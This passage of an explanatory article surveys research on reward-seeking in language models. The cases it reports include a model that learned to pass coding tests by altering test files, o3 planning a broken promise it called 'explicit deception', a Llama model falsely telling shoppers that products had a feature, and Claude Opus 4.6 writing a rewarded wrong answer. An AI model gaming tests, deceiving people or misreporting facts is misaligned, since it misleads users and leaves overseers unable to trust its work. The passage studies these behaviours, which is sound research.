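Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had rewarded a copy of gpt-oss-120b for passing coding tests, and the copy learned to pass them by altering the test files. On one question of style, the average shift towards the grader's supposed preference was 33 points in the original model and 86 in the cheating one. In another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

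Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models they had trained, one to please the user, one the grader and one the company's leaders. The method usually identified whom a model had been trained to please, but on three of four tests the model trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly. Models also sometimes failed to recall what they had learned from the documents, so a small difference could mean the method had failed. The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run, although it involves much larger models than Howe and Carroll's.

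The models in these experiments act on their beliefs about reward, which differs from motivated reasoning, where the prospect of reward influences what is believed. A reward-seeking model gains nothing from a false belief about its grader, and it does not need to deceive itself about the task. In one response, the late version of o3 planned in its reasoning to make the promise and break it, and described this as "explicit deception".

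### Distorted belief or trained habit

Like a partisan who repeats the group's opinions, a model can state a claim without believing it. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing what models told users with a separate measure of what they believed, before and after training for user satisfaction. The models advised shoppers who wanted a product with a particular feature. The researchers either told the model that the cheapest product had the feature, told it that the product lacked the feature, or left the matter open. The table shows how often a Llama model claimed that the product had the feature.

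| Information given to the model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not stated | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

To measure belief, Liang and colleagues asked the model a multiple-choice question about the feature and recorded the probability it gave each answer. Training changed these probabilities much less than it changed the model's claims to shoppers. The researchers conclude that training had mainly made the model less committed to reporting the truth and had not confused it about what was true. After training, more than 80% of responses received the top rating for satisfaction, but the estimated harm to shoppers from true but misleading statements nearly doubled.

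This is good evidence that training produced a habit, but multiple-choice answers are also outputs. Training on conversations with shoppers may not have changed how the model answers quizzes. If so, there is no special reason to treat either what it tells shoppers or what it answers in quizzes as its real belief.

An unplanned conflict between the correct answer and the rewarded one arose in the training of a much larger model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's system card for the model, a report published with it in 2026, describes a geometry problem whose correct answer was 24. Because of an error in the training data, the model had earned more reward for answering 48. It repeatedly worked out that the answer was 24 but kept writing 48, with complaints that it was doing so "by accident", and finally answered 48. Anthropic's researchers traced this answer to an internal feature that promoted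 "48" and was already active while the model read the problem.

In this case, reward changed the model's answer but not its calculation. The model also did not rationalise the answer, perhaps because arithmetic leaves little room for a plausible justification. Howe and Carroll's principles were vague enough to reinterpret, and Kunda's theory predicts more bias when there is such room for interpretation. Anthropic often saw this conflict between calculation and answer when a training label was wrong, but did not see similar distress in ordinary pilot use.

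Several experiments could test whether Howe and Carroll's copies had distorted beliefs. If the copy trained to choose immediate payoffs misunderstands the principle of long-term benefit, it should also make mistakes on tasks that do not ask it to recommend a payoff, such as betting on how an impartial reader would apply the principle. Smolin and Wilder's method could combine many such answers into a single credence. If the copy bets correctly but still recommends the immediate payoff, it has probably learned a habit of choosing and justifying that option.

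Researchers could also replace the copy's reasoning with an accurate reading of the principles and let it finish the response. If it still recommended the immediate payoff, its original reasoning probably made little difference to the choice. If it changed its recommendation, the reasoning mattered, and a biased reading of the principles could have helped produce the original choice. A probe trained to detect which option the principles favour could add evidence from the copy's internal activations, provided that the copy's training had not also changed how it represents which option they favour.

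The same tests would be more informative on larger models with less one-sided training. Howe and Carroll doubt that a leading developer would train a model entirely on data that conflicts with its principles. They ask what would happen if only 5% of the training responses were problematic. The model might reason badly in about 5% of cases, or it might learn to ignore the conflicting examples.
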